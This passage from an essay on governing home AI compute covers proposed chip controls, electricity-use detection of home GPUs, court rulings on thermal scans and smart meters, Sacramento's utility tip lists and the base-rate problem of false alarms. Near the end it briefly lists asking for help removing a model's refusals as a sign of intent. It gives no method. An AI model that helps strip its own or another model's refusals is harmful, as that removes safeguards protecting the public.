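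Nobody has built a working chip of the first kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread, so work that started now would take effect between about 2032 and 2034. It also argues that such chips needn't be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering costs more than compliance or leaves evidence for inspectors. That standard suits a data centre that inspectors visit, but a gaming card spends years in a private home, and one published workaround could serve every owner, as with the mining limiter. Licences would also give whoever held the keys power over millions of people's computers, and a fault or stolen keys could disable many of them at once.

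Current proposals are much narrower. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require companies to add a location-checking feature to chips already covered by export rules before exporting them. This would probably include an exported RTX 5090, because its score is above 4,800. It wouldn't include slower gaming cards or cards sold to American customers, though NVIDIA might find it simpler to put the feature in every unit.

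These schemes would not cover the millions of existing cards. Nobody can add security circuits to a finished chip, and a control delivered in a driver update works only if the owner installs it. A government could ban older cards and demand their return, but it doesn't know who has them.

### What a home computer shows from outside

Authorities might still be able to find a card that they can't control. Training and inference use electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, and the rest of the computer might bring the total to about 800. Running constantly for a 30-day month, the computer would use 576 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The table compares this with some larger installations and with approximate figures for ordinary American households.

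| Load | Power while running | Use in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with one RTX 5090, always on | 0.8 kW | 576 kWh |
| Five RTX 5090s, cards alone, always on | 2.9 kW | 2,070 kWh |
| Sixteen H100s, chips alone, always on | 11.2 kW | 8,060 kWh |
| Two servers holding sixteen H100s, at full power | 20.4 kW | 14,700 kWh |
| Portable heater, 8 hours a day | 1.5 kW | 360 kWh |
| Central air conditioning, 8 hours a day | 3.5 kW | 840 kWh |
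| Electric car charger, for 1,000 miles of driving | 7.2 kW | 300 kWh |
| Average American home, everything included | about 1.2 kW on average | about 900 kWh |

One computer gives off about half as much heat as a portable heater. An observer could probably notice sixteen H100s, the proposed treaty's limit, since most houses would need special wiring and substantial cooling to run them. The person with $10,000 would be harder to detect than that, but easier than someone with one computer. Their five cards would roughly triple an average home's electricity use, though a large house with a heated pool might use as much.

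Steady electricity use could also be a clue, because a training run continues day and night while gamers stop to sleep. But aquarium heaters, dehumidifiers, home servers and mining computers also run day and night. Someone who only runs a downloaded model may need the card for just an hour or two in the evening, when other people are playing games. Better chips will also do more work with each unit of electricity, so a given amount of training will become harder to detect.

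*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, even in a data centre, and that no published study measures how often such detection raises false alarms. The best classifiers it cites identified training with 95 per cent accuracy, but they had access to network traffic and measurements from inside the machines, which an electricity company doesn't have.

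### How courts treated the search for cannabis

Growing cannabis indoors and training AI at home both turn a lot of electricity into heat, so they look similar from the outside. In 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his Oregon home scanned it with a thermal camera from a car on the street. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

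In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the agents' thermal scan of a home was a search that required a warrant. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects people when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by entering. The dissenters argued that the camera had only measured heat leaving the building, which anyone might notice when snow melts on one part of a roof. Scalia's wording may have weakened the protection over time, since anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

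Electricity meters raise a different problem because the utility already has the data. The city of Naperville, Illinois, replaced residents' meters with smart meters that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents who objected couldn't keep a traditional meter. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting this data was a search because a home's pattern of electricity use can reveal what people are doing inside. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted to run its grid better and wasn't looking for crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made the data easier for police to obtain.

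### The Sacramento electricity lists

From about 2014, police in Sacramento, California, went further by asking the public utility, SMUD, for lists of homes that used a lot of electricity. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes the programme's later years. About every three months, a police employee requested the names and addresses of all customers in certain zip codes who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the past month. The utility then picked out homes whose use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour daily cycle, because growers keep lamps on for 18 hours while the plants are young and 12 once they mature.

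Police generally sent a warning letter to households using up to 8,000 kWh and investigated heavier users directly. They applied for a search warrant only if they found further evidence. The city argued that it never received detailed hourly readings and had no other effective way to find illegal growers before a fire or violent crime. It reported that nearly 97 per cent of its investigations into growing began with the utility's data. That figure doesn't show how often the data correctly identified illegal growers.

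EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers represented residents suing the city and SMUD, says the utility gave police more than 33,000 tips in a decade. SMUD has 650,000 customers, so this would be about 5 per cent of them if each tip concerned a different household, though repeat tips probably make the true share lower. The minimum monthly use for a tip fell from 7,000 kWh in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The city says this was because growers had switched to more efficient equipment to avoid notice. Each reduction also caught more households with large families, air conditioners or heat pumps. One SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh in a month at home.

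There seems to be no public count of how many of the 33,000 tips were wrong, but some certainly were. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the residents who sued, had never grown cannabis. He uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. In EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al*, he describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. On the first, a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside to get in and search without a warrant. On the second, the deputies said SMUD had told them about his electricity use, called him a liar and threatened to arrest him.

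The lawsuit also alleged that the programme singled out Asian residents. According to EFF, an analyst gave "4k, Asian" as grounds for suspecting one home, and a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before passing it on. These are one side's claims, but in any search of this kind, analysts may rely on their prejudices when the data can't distinguish guilty households from innocent ones.

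In Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), the judge found that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. The utility must stop giving police lists by zip code unless the police have an ongoing investigation. According to the ruling, as quoted by EFF, regular requests for everyone's data in the hope of finding unreported crimes didn't count as an ongoing investigation. The judge rejected the claim under the state constitution and all the claims against the city. The decision therefore rests on a California statute, which the legislature could change, and courts in other states need not follow it.

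Sacramento's rules would have missed most home AI projects. An average home with one RTX 5090 running constantly would use about 1,480 kWh a month, roughly half the minimum for the first list. With five cards, it would use nearly 3,000 kWh and appear on that list, but the utility would have removed it from the second because its steady load wouldn't match the 12-hour or 18-hour cycle. Police could look for steady loads instead, but these are much less distinctive than a lamp that switches on and off at the same times every day.

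### Why a good detector would mostly be wrong

Suppose a government banned some use of gaming cards and somebody invented a far better detector than any described so far. Assume that ten million people each own one powerful card and that 100 of them are breaking the rule. The detector catches 99 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

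False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Investigators would get about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. If checking each alarm took ten hours, the work would occupy roughly 550 full-time officers for a year. If accuracy were 95 per cent for both groups, as it is for the classifiers in data centres, there would be more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one.

As with background checks on people who buy cards, false alarms far outnumber true ones because violators are so rare. A detector that caught every violator would barely change the ratio, since it would add only one true alarm. For true alarms to equal false ones, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent owner in 100,000. The number of violators is a guess. If there were 100,000, half of all alarms would be true, but with that many violators, catching even most of them might not prevent a disaster.

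### Starting from a tip

Police do much better with the same detector if they already have reason to suspect someone. Suppose tips and other evidence lead them to 1,000 people, of whom ten are violators. The detector would flag all or nearly all of the ten and about ten of the 990 others, so about half of its alarms would be true. The agents in the Kyllo case used informants first and the camera afterwards. This approach is also much easier to defend in court, since the Sacramento judgment does not rule out utilities sharing data in an ongoing investigation.

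This calculation is still optimistic, because it assumes that electricity use is unrelated to why someone was reported. People whose neighbours report them for running noisy computers are likely to use a lot of power, even if they are only mining cryptocurrency or making animated films. If the detector flagged a fifth of the innocent people on the list, there would be about 20 false alarms for each true one.

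Shops could provide some of the first leads by reporting customers who buy, say, five RTX 5090s and can't explain why, much as European shops report suspicious purchases of chemicals. But small film studios and computer builders also buy that many, and a second-hand sale between strangers may leave no useful record.

Online activity would probably help more because it can reveal what someone intends. Thousands of people download the same popular model, so the download alone is weak evidence. Investigators would have more specific evidence if someone wrote on a forum about wanting to cause mass deaths, asked for help removing a model's refusals, or released a model modified for attacks. A company that hosts models may also have closed the person's account after a series of alarming requests. With enough evidence, police could ask a judge for a warrant to search the person's home and computer.

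People would still have to read the reports, and a security service with 100,000 false alarms to check would be even more likely to overlook a name than Norway's was to overlook Breivik's. Most of these leads also depend on the person talking to someone or buying something unusual, so the police would have almost nothing to start from if someone already owned one gaming card, downloaded a popular model and told nobody.
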